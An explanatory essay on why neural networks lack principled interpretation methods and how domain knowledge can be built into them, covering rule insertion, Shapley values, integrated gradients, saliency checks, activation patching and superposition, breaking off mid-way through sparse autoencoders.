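# Why neural networks lack a principled method of interpretation, and how domain knowledge can be built into them

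## What explaining a network and giving it prior knowledge involve

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. These networks recognise images, translate text and power today's chatbots. Interpreting a trained network means trying to find out how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Building in domain knowledge means giving the network what people know about a problem apart from the training examples, such as a law of physics or a rule that doctors follow. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2021) listed both among the things a scientist needs when working with a machine, and said it is not obvious how to do either with deep networks (*Incorporating Domain Knowledge into Deep Neural Networks*).

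A medical case shows why someone might want both to explain a network and to give it prior knowledge. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Presumably they died less often in the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might then have treated them less. A doctor who could see what the model had learned would have objected, and building in the medical fact that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would have prevented the problem.

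### Layers, weights and training

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The unit then applies a fixed function to z. Older networks often use the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to 1 when z is well above zero and close to 0 when z is well below it. The result is the unit's activation for that input, which it passes to the next layer. The first layer holds the input (pixels, or a patient's test results) and the last layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called "hidden" because the training examples contain no target values for them.

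Training sets the weights and biases. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, for instance by summing the squared differences. Gradient descent works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η (eta) is a small step size. The computer repeats this step many times. The formula adjusts each weight to reduce the loss and contains nothing about what a unit means. Very different sets of weights may fit the examples equally well. Lipton imagines a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that has learned "orange" scores as well on them as one that has learned "basketball". Whatever leads a learning method to one of these solutions rather than the other is its inductive bias, and domain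 knowledge is one way to supply it.

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can recompute every activation, so in one sense the network is completely open to inspection. But large networks lack all three kinds of transparency that Lipton distinguishes. A model is simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if there is a proof that training arrives at a unique solution.

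Besides their size, networks are hard to interpret because the meaning of a weight depends on the rest of the model. This is true even of a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Lipton notes that the weight connecting vaccination with flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age. Hidden layers make the problem worse because they usually hold distributed representations. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* that a single number in such a representation is nearly meaningless without its neighbours.

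### Four demands on an explanation

An explanation therefore has to be shorter or more meaningful than the list of weights. It will leave things out, and someone has to decide which omissions are acceptable. A principled method of interpretation settles four matters before anyone looks at the results:

1. what it explains (a single decision, the behaviour on a whole task, the job of one unit);
2. what makes an answer correct;
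3. when the answer is unique;
4. what observation would prove it wrong.

Counterfactual explanations come fairly close to a principled method. A counterfactual explanation of a refused loan is the smallest change to the application that would have got it approved. It has a clear object, this one refusal, and a clear standard of correctness, which is that the change must flip the decision and no smaller change may do so. Running the network on the altered application can show that the first condition fails, and finding a smaller change that works shows that the second does. It is less clear that there is only one correct explanation, because raising the applicant's income and lowering the debt may both work, and which change counts as smaller depends on how one compares income with debt.

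An explanation is unique, or identifiable, if the available evidence allows no other. For example, two numbers that add up to 10 can't be identified from their sum alone, but if they also differ by 2, they must be 6 and 4. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that looks for the internal parts and steps behind a network's behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of this field, describes work on whether only one circuit, or part of the network, accounts for a behaviour, and whether that circuit implements only one algorithm. Experiments on small networks have found many circuits that account for the same behaviour and many algorithms that fit the same circuit.

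Correctness is also hard to define. An explanation is usually called faithful if it agrees with what the network does, but it can match the network's outputs and still misdescribe the internal steps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how evidence about those steps falls short. Researchers can often read information off a network's activations even though the network doesn't use it. They can also intervene by changing an activation and observing the output. This can establish that a component matters, but several accounts of what the component does may predict the same change in output. When researchers switch off one component, others may also compensate, so the measured effect is partly due to them.

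Mechanistic interpretability has no agreed standard for settling such cases. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also find no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They instead estimate whether two networks share an interpretation, which does not require writing the interpretation down first.

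In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 explainability papers from the three main machine-learning conferences, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. The researchers used a language model to read the papers, and when they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 22. Even with that error rate, the 77% is still a large majority. The 11% is less certain, though the share was between 7% and 16% at every conference.

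The same researchers surveyed 34 practitioners and researchers who had used explanation methods. Fifteen of them (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet 26 of the 34 found the methods at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more likely to respond, but the results suggest that satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that it is right.

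Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that interpretation may develop through trial and error, with theory following later, as deep learning did. They answer that in deep learning anyone could always check whether predictions improved on a benchmark, whereas explanation research has no comparable measure of progress. That seems right for explanations whose correctness nobody has defined, but their answer is weaker when an explanation leads to a testable prediction, which is the fourth demand.

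### Kinds of knowledge and where they enter

The standard survey of ways to build prior knowledge into a model is *Informed Machine Learning*, by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019). *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026) still uses it to compare ways of modelling a power system. Von Rueden and colleagues define knowledge as validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts. It may come from science, everyday life or specialists' experience, and the more formally it is written down, the easier it is to build in. The survey found eight forms of such knowledge.

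| Form of knowledge | Example | Where it usually enters |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equations and inequalities | Water deeper in a lake is at least as dense as water above it | Learning algorithm |
| Differential equations | The heat equation | Learning algorithm, set of possible models |
| Simulation results | Computer-generated traffic scenes | Training data |
| Spatial invariances | An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120° | Set of possible models |
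| Logic rules | If A and B, then C | Set of possible models, learning algorithm |
| Knowledge graphs | "Man wears shirt" | Set of possible models |
| Probabilistic relations | Two variables are independent of each other | Learning algorithm |
| Human feedback | Input from a person through a keyboard or mouse | Learning algorithm |

The lake rule can illustrate all four entry points. An engineer could simulate the lake and add the results to the training data, which would show the rule in the examples but not enforce it. Or the engineer could restrict the set of possible models to networks whose predicted density can never fall with depth. Adding a penalty for violations to the loss changes the learning algorithm, but the trained network may still break the rule where the data conflict with it. At the fourth entry point, the final model, the engineer could leave training unchanged and discard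 any prediction that violates the rule.

Most of the methods in the survey aim to improve predictions or use less data. Only the checks on the finished model are mainly meant to ensure that its results conform to prior knowledge. So when a paper reports that adding knowledge raised accuracy, we usually can't tell whether the finished model still contains that knowledge in the form the expert supplied.

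### When the two tasks were one cycle

In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin treated inserting knowledge into a network and interpreting the network as parts of a single procedure. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes how to translate an expert's rules into a network's weights and then train the network on examples. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes the last step, turning the trained network back into rules.

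The translation is simple enough to do by hand. Each condition in a rule becomes a link of weight 4, or −4 if the condition is negated. If a rule has P positive conditions, the unit for its conclusion gets a bias of −4(P − ½). For the rule "if A and B, then C" this gives weights of 4 and 4 and a bias of −6. When both conditions hold, z = 4 + 4 − 6 = +2, which the logistic function turns into an activation of about 0.88. When only one holds, z = 4 − 6 = −2 and the activation is about 0.12. The margin of 2 on either side of zero does not depend on the number of conditions. An "or" uses the same weights but a bias of −2, so one condition is enough to bring z to +2.

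At this point the network does just what the rules prescribe, and everyone knows what each unit means because someone has just assigned the meaning. Towell and Shavlik then add links of weight close to zero between neighbouring layers, in case the rules have missed something, and start gradient descent. Suppose that training raises the weight on A from 4 to 7 and leaves the rest alone:

| A holds | B holds | z before training | z after training |
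|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −6 | −6 |
| yes | no | −2 | +1 |
| no | yes | −2 | −2 |
| yes | yes | +2 | +5 |

The unit now switches on whenever A holds, regardless of B, but its label is still "A and B". Someone has to examine the network to learn what the unit now means, which is a research problem when thousands of links all change at once.

Towell and Shavlik's 1993 extraction method groups the links into each unit by similar weight, replaces the weights in each group with their average, and drops groups that cannot or do not affect the result. It then readjusts the biases and expresses what remains as rules such as "at least two of these three conditions". They tested it on two problems in DNA analysis. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences that mark the beginning of a gene. The experts' original rules had identified none of the 53 promoters in the data. The rules extracted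 after training classified new sequences about as well as the network did. On the training examples, they gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for the promoter problem and 93% for the second problem.

However, agreement fell to 10% and 31% on the examples the network got wrong. Those figures probably come from few cases, since trained networks make few mistakes on their training examples. But an explanation would be most useful for a network's mistakes, and these rules mostly failed to reproduce them.

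The method also assumes that training leaves the meaning of the units largely unchanged. Towell and Shavlik found this to be usually true in the networks they examined, but acknowledged that large shifts occur, especially when the original rules lack a term that the problem requires and training changes an existing unit to fill the gap. In the promoter network, training eliminated all the inserted rules about the twist of the DNA helix. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence against the biological hypothesis behind those rules. They may well have been right, in which case the loss was an improvement. But because the method lets data correct the expert's rules, it cannot guarantee that those rules will survive training.

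Research on the two halves has since grown large, and Ciatto and colleagues count 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained models and 117 for injecting it. Many of the newer injection methods put rules into the loss rather than the initial weights. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) call the old procedure the neurosymbolic cycle. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, they observe that the field still lacks general conditions under which either half works, and that knowledge written directly into the weights may disappear as training continues. A more basic difficulty, they add, is that claiming a network contains a rule requires a mapping from its activations to statements about the world. If any mapping is allowed, every network represents all possible knowledge.

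## Explanations derived from axioms

An attribution gives each input of a network a share of the credit for one output. If a bank's network scores a loan application, an attribution might assign 0.3 of the score to income and −0.1 to existing debt. Attribution needs no mapping from activations to statements about the world, because it deals only with the network's inputs and outputs. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 respondents had used attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. Only ten respondents gave rigorous research as a reason for choosing their method.

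It is hard to choose between 16 techniques when nobody has the right answers to compare them with. One common test alters the pixels that received the most credit and measures how far the network's score drops. But Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the score may drop simply because the altered picture looks like nothing in the training data. They could think of no empirical test that would tell apart this effect, faults in the network and faults in the attribution method. So they listed properties that any fair division of credit should have, then looked for a method that has them. If only one method does, anyone who accepts the properties has to accept the method. This is the strongest case for attribution, because it is meant to supply an object to compute, a standard of correctness and a unique answer before anyone looks at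 a result.

### Shapley values

The oldest argument of this kind comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together. Let v(S) be what a group S earns on its own. The Shapley value of player i, out of n players, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the size of the group and the sum runs over every group S that leaves i out. The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The first is the fraction of all orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i. In other words, the players arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the average of what they add on arrival.

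Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's inputs as the players and took v(S) to be the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. They named the result SHAP. According to their theorem, only one division of credit has these three properties:

- Local accuracy: the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and v(∅), the expected output when no input is known.
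- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets no credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every group, its credit does not fall.

The theorem also needs a fourth property, symmetry, by which two inputs that add the same amount to every group get equal credit. Lundberg and Lee had considered it redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample using the product x₁x₂x₃ with all three inputs equal to 1. Suppose that unknown inputs count as 0, and that we always reveal x₁, x₂ and x₃ in that order and credit each with what it adds to the product. The product stays at 0 until we reveal x₃, so x₃ gets all the credit. This rule has all three of the listed properties but violates symmetry. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) proves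 the corrected theorem in full. The correction is minor, since few people would object to requiring symmetry.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues started from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes. On its own, the gradient can miss an input that matters. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input.

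Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a straight line to the actual input x from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of information. For pictures the baseline is often a black image. The credit for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average of ½ times the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is exactly how much the output has changed.

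The credits from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The method also gives no credit to an input that the function ignores. It is linear, so if one network's output is a weighted sum of two others', its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. It also satisfies implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their weights differ. An attribution can therefore be faithful only to a network's outputs, not to its internal steps.

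Other methods share these properties with integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only symmetric method among those that follow a single path from baseline to input, but averages over several paths have the same properties. Shapley values are such an average, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs one at a time from baseline to actual value. The two methods can disagree. For the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

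Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, noted that others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supplied four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Sundararajan and Najmi traced the difference between integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values to a single axiom. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, meaning that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the credits are proportional to the inputs. Baseline Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, meaning that if the output never falls as an input rises, neither does that input's credit. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns credits of 180 and 36, while baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46. Both axioms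 sound reasonable, and the network provides no basis for choosing between them.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients still requires a choice of baseline. For example, the function f = x₁ · x₂ has an output of 1 at the point (1, 1). The straight line to that point from the baseline (0, 0) runs through the points (α, α). The slope with respect to x₁ equals x₂, which is α, so its average along the line is ½. The same is true for x₂ by symmetry, so each input gets an attribution of ½.

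If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, x₁ already has its final value, so the factor x₁ − x₁′ is zero and x₁ gets no credit. x₂ goes from 0 to 1 with a constant slope of 1 and gets all the credit. Shapley values computed from the same two baselines give the same figures.

Both results satisfy every axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a baseline where the output is near zero, but this doesn't decide between the two baselines, because f is exactly zero at both. The results differ because one compares the output of 1 with the output when both inputs are off, and the other compares it with the output when only x₂ is off.

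Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful. An applicant refused a loan can finish high school but cannot become younger, so a helpful baseline would keep the applicant's age and alter only what the applicant can change. This works well for loans, where someone can say which comparison matters. For photographs, the black baseline is mostly a convention. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, which is zero for a black pixel with this baseline, so black pixels never get any credit, even if the network has recognised a black cat.

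### Filling in missing inputs

Shapley values raise a similar difficulty. They require the network's output when only a subset S of the inputs is known, but most networks can't run with inputs missing, so the method must supply the missing values. Lundberg and Lee defined this output, v(S), conditionally, as the average over cases that share the known values. Because this average is difficult to compute, they suggested approximating it by drawing the missing inputs independently of the known ones.

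When inputs are related, the two ways of filling gaps can give very different answers. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with the function f = x₁, which ignores x₂ altogether. In their data x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 1 half the time. For the case (1, 1), the values of v are:

| Known inputs | Conditional filling | Independent filling |
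|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional filling, whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25. With independent filling, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

Conditional filling thus gives half the credit to an input that the function never uses. This violates no axiom, because the axioms apply to v, and v depends on x₂ in that column. But the reader of the explanation wants to know about f. Janzing and colleagues argue that to find out what an input does in a model, one should set it by hand and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. This intervention on the computation leads to independent filling.

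The choice of how to fill in removed inputs can change which inputs get credit. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten inputs. Conditional filling from the training data also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores patients' sex could wrongly conclude that the model uses it. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten inputs got identical credit. With the noise, no two patients share an exact value, so any one input identifies the patient, and whichever input is added first gets all the credit.

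The problem with independent filling is that it can run the function on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 in the example. A network's output there could be anything without affecting its accuracy on real cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that for a class of simple functions of two inputs that always coincide, independently filled Shapley values give no information about the predictions for other cases that can occur.

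Researchers still disagree about which kind of filling is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional filling as standard, Günther and colleagues call independent filling widely used, and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) warns that conditional filling can mislead. Janzing and colleagues seem right to prefer independent filling if the question is what the network does with an input. Conditional filling suits the question of how much knowing an input helps someone predict the output.

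The same distinction applies when attribution methods give credit to suppressor variables, which are inputs with no statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes many methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, for doing this. Suppose one microphone records a voice together with traffic noise, and a second records only the traffic. A network can recover the voice by subtracting the second recording from the first, although the second contains no trace of the voice. Giving credit to the second microphone correctly describes this network, and misleads only a reader who takes it to mean that traffic noise carries information about the voice.

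Duplicate inputs cause a further problem, however one fills the gaps. If x₁ and x₂ never differ in the data, training could as easily have produced f = x₂ as f = x₁. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such situations no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful to the trained model, stable across equally good models and able to rank every pair. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line core argument. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that keeps the same order for both models is wrong about one of them, and a ranking that ties the two inputs doesn't rank the pair. A scientist therefore can't use a ranking of a single trained model's inputs to find out which of two closely related measurements matters.

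### Saliency maps and random networks

For image classifiers, attributions usually take the form of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. Many of these maps look convincing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), tested whether they depend on what the network has learned. The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. In a second experiment, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

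Maps of the plain gradient changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map with either set of weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared its maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any training.

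With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after many layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when positive and negative credit were counted separately. The formula multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline the input picture remains visible in the map. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of a working network.

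*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the images and the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. So a method that failed in 2018 may still be useful for some tasks. Passing shows only that a map changes when the weights do, not that the map is correct. Similar tests have nevertheless spread to other kinds of interpretation, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts.

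### Why attributions can be no better than guessing

People usually consult an attribution to predict something, such as whether the score would rise if the applicant earned slightly more, or whether the network relies on an input it ought to ignore. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that every complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail entirely at such tasks.

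A case with a single input shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two functions:

- A: f(x) = x
- B: f(x) = 4x up to x = ½, and 3 − 2x after that

A and B are both 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for each. But a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell A from B, so they must have the same chance of answering "rises" for both. If that chance is 80%, they are right 80% of the time for A and 20% of the time for B. Whatever the chance, the two success rates add up to 100%.

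Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a test to decide between two hypotheses about the network. They show that the test's worst-case success rates under the two hypotheses cannot add up to more than 100%. "No better than guessing" refers to this sum.

The theorem assumes that the method is complete, and that it is linear on functions that add up a separate contribution from each input. Each input then gets credit for its own contribution, so the trick with A and B works for every input at once. The theorem also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave alike near the case at hand but differ further away. Functions made of a few straight pieces are enough, and neural networks can represent those. The proof keeps the behaviour near the case fixed and adds bends elsewhere to give the attributions any chosen values. Completeness, which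 had seemed an obvious virtue, makes this possible because it ties the attributions to a baseline that may lie far from the case.

This is a worst-case result. It doesn't imply that networks trained on real data have bends like B's, and in a nearly linear model the attributions may predict small changes quite well. But a user who relies on the attributions needs some reason to believe the network is nearly linear, and the attributions don't provide one.

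A defender of explanation can reply that the theorem rules out only methods meant to serve every purpose at once. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly argue that once someone has stated the question precisely, running the model repeatedly can answer it better than many elaborate attribution methods. At x = 1.01, function A gives 1.01 and B gives 0.98, so a single run of each shows whether its output rises. Checking a counterfactual explanation of a refused loan works the same way.

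This reply keeps the aim of explaining a network, but mostly by doing without attribution. Answering a question about every small change to hundreds of inputs also takes a great many runs, and sampling only some of the changes leaves the others unchecked. In addition, people often turn to attribution before they have a precise question, for instance when they are looking for bugs. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm in that setting. They are concerned about legal and safety-critical uses, where the recipient expects to be able to rely on the explanation.

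Günther and colleagues also extend the theory by asking when an attribution does tell the user something. They begin with the set of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows about it. Seeing the model's prediction for one case rules out some of these functions, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. They count an explanation as informative if it reduces the number of patterns of predictions that the remaining functions can produce on a random sample of other cases. This criterion is easy to meet, because an explanation only has to rule out a few patterns very close to the original case.

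Common explanation methods are uninformative when the user knows little about the model. A gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the function is differentiable, or even that it is linear apart from tiny wiggles, because a wiggle can give the function any slope at a single point. SHAP with independent filling is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its values depend only on the average output and on points that share at least one coordinate with the input being explained, and a deep tree can make any predictions in tiny regions elsewhere. The result holds even for sums of one-input trees, where SHAP recovers each input's contribution exactly, because an input's contribution at one value need not resemble its contribution at nearby values.

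The same methods become informative when the user knows that the model is simple. Gradients are informative if the slope is bounded and cannot change faster than some known rate. SHAP is informative if the depth of the tree is limited, since a tree of depth K can take at most 2ᴷ different values. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplying explanations together with facts about the model's stability. For a neural network, someone would first have to establish those facts, either by analysing the trained network or by restricting what training can produce.

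## Explanations found by taking the network apart

Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the steps by which a network arrives at its output, which attributions can't show. Its proponents argue that a trained network must carry out some particular series of steps, and that anyone who has the weights can look for them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) claimed that researchers can find "meaningful algorithms in the weights" by studying the connections between neurons, or units.

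On this view, an explanation describes the algorithm the network runs. If the description is right, changing an activation inside the network should change the output in the way the description implies. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares mechanistic interpretability to biology, but such experiments are far easier on a network than on a brain, because researchers can overwrite any activation and run the same input again.

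### Activation patching

The basic experiment copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose a language model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know which units carry the landmark's city. Activation patching takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save every activation.
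2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence and record how strongly it favours "Paris" over "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value and let the calculation continue from there.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris".

If the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is +4 in the first run, −4 in the second and +2 after patching, the patch has closed 6/8 of the gap, or 75%. The two sentences should differ only in the landmark, because a patch also carries over any other difference between them.

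The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a unit's value from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run tests whether that unit is enough to produce "Paris", while copying the other way tests whether the model can still produce "Paris" without it. If two units both carry the city and either is enough, each passes the first test, but overwriting just one in the second test doesn't change the answer. Patching also shares a weakness with filling in missing inputs independently, since it mixes two runs into a state the network might never reach by itself.

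### Circuit discovery

Circuit discovery repeats this kind of test across a whole network. The researcher picks a behaviour, a set of inputs that show it and a score for how well the network performs it. A program then works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the value passing through with the value from a contrasting input. If the score changes by less than a chosen threshold, the program keeps the replacement. Otherwise, it restores the connection. The restored connections form the circuit. Finally, the researcher replaces every value outside the circuit at once and sees whether the network still shows the behaviour.

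A lower threshold gives a larger circuit. The circuit can also depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the output depends on the larger of two activations that are always equal on the chosen inputs. The program can remove either one without changing the output, but not both, so it keeps whichever it tests second. Both possible circuits pass the final check. Unless a circuit comes with a proof, passing the check guarantees nothing about untested inputs.

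### Causal abstraction

A circuit shows which parts matter but not what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a claim about what they compute. The researcher writes down a simpler algorithm with named variables, matches each variable to a place in the network, and checks whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the activations at that place.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes s = x + y and then adds z, and that a group of units G holds s. The researcher runs the network on (5, 1, 1), saves the activations of G, and copies them into a run on (1, 2, 3), which would normally give 6. The predicted output depends on what G holds:

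| What G holds | Value copied in | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| y + z | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| x alone | 5 | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |

Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the prediction. An output of 3 would refute the original hypothesis, so causal abstraction meets the requirement that an explanation be falsifiable. It does less well on uniqueness, because the test checks what G holds and not how the earlier layers produced it. A network that had memorised a table of sums would therefore pass the same test as one that computed x + y.

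The variable may also lie along a direction that involves many units. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction along which swaps have the predicted effect. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that it can find directions that only appear to carry the variable. For example, one unit might be +1 or −1 depending on some property of the input but have no effect on the output, while a second unit would affect the output but is always 0. Swapping along the diagonal between them turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). This activates the second unit and changes the output, so the network appears to use the property even though it does not in normal operation.

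*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that the technical definition behind this warning is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions. This objection is fair, but the two-unit example still shows that a successful swap isn't enough evidence when a search has chosen the direction. The researcher should also check that the units affecting the output vary with the property when nobody intervenes.

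### Superposition

Researchers studying circuits soon found neurons that seemed to have several meanings, which made the work harder. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, a term that describes their behavior without explaining it.

The best-known explanation is superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. (A layer has as many dimensions as it has units.) Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can work in a very small network. It squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list of activations h and then tries to recover them:

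h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to 0. Training minimises the squared errors (xᵢ − xᵢ′)², each weighted by the importance of its feature.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. Reading a feature means measuring how far h extends along its direction. A feature of strength 1 reads as 1 along its own direction and as cos 120° = −0.5 along each of the other two. With the bias b at zero, the network recovers the following:

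| Active features | Reading before ReLU | Reading after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly because ReLU removes the false readings. When two features are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out completely. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference.

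Superposition therefore helps only if features are rarely active together. Suppose all three features matter equally and each is independently on, with strength 1, with probability p. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always output p for the third, which has an average loss of p(1 − p). The 120° arrangement has a loss of 0.5 when two features are on and a loss of 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The two averages are equal at p = 1/3. Superposition's loss is about 65 times smaller when each feature is on 1% of the time, but more than twice as large when each is on half the time.

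The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained showed the same pattern. With 20 features and five dimensions, a network kept only the five most important features when all were usually active. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. This shows that superposition can occur in neural networks, though they thought it "very unclear" how far their results generalise to networks used in practice.

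Superposition would make single neurons misleading. In the 120° example, if the first feature points along the first unit's axis, the second unit has an activation of about 0.87 for the second feature and −0.87 for the third. Neither unit represents only the second feature, although the network recovers that feature perfectly when it occurs alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does have more features than neurons, researchers have to find the features' directions some other way. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained for this purpose. It rewrites the activations h of the original network as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

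f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

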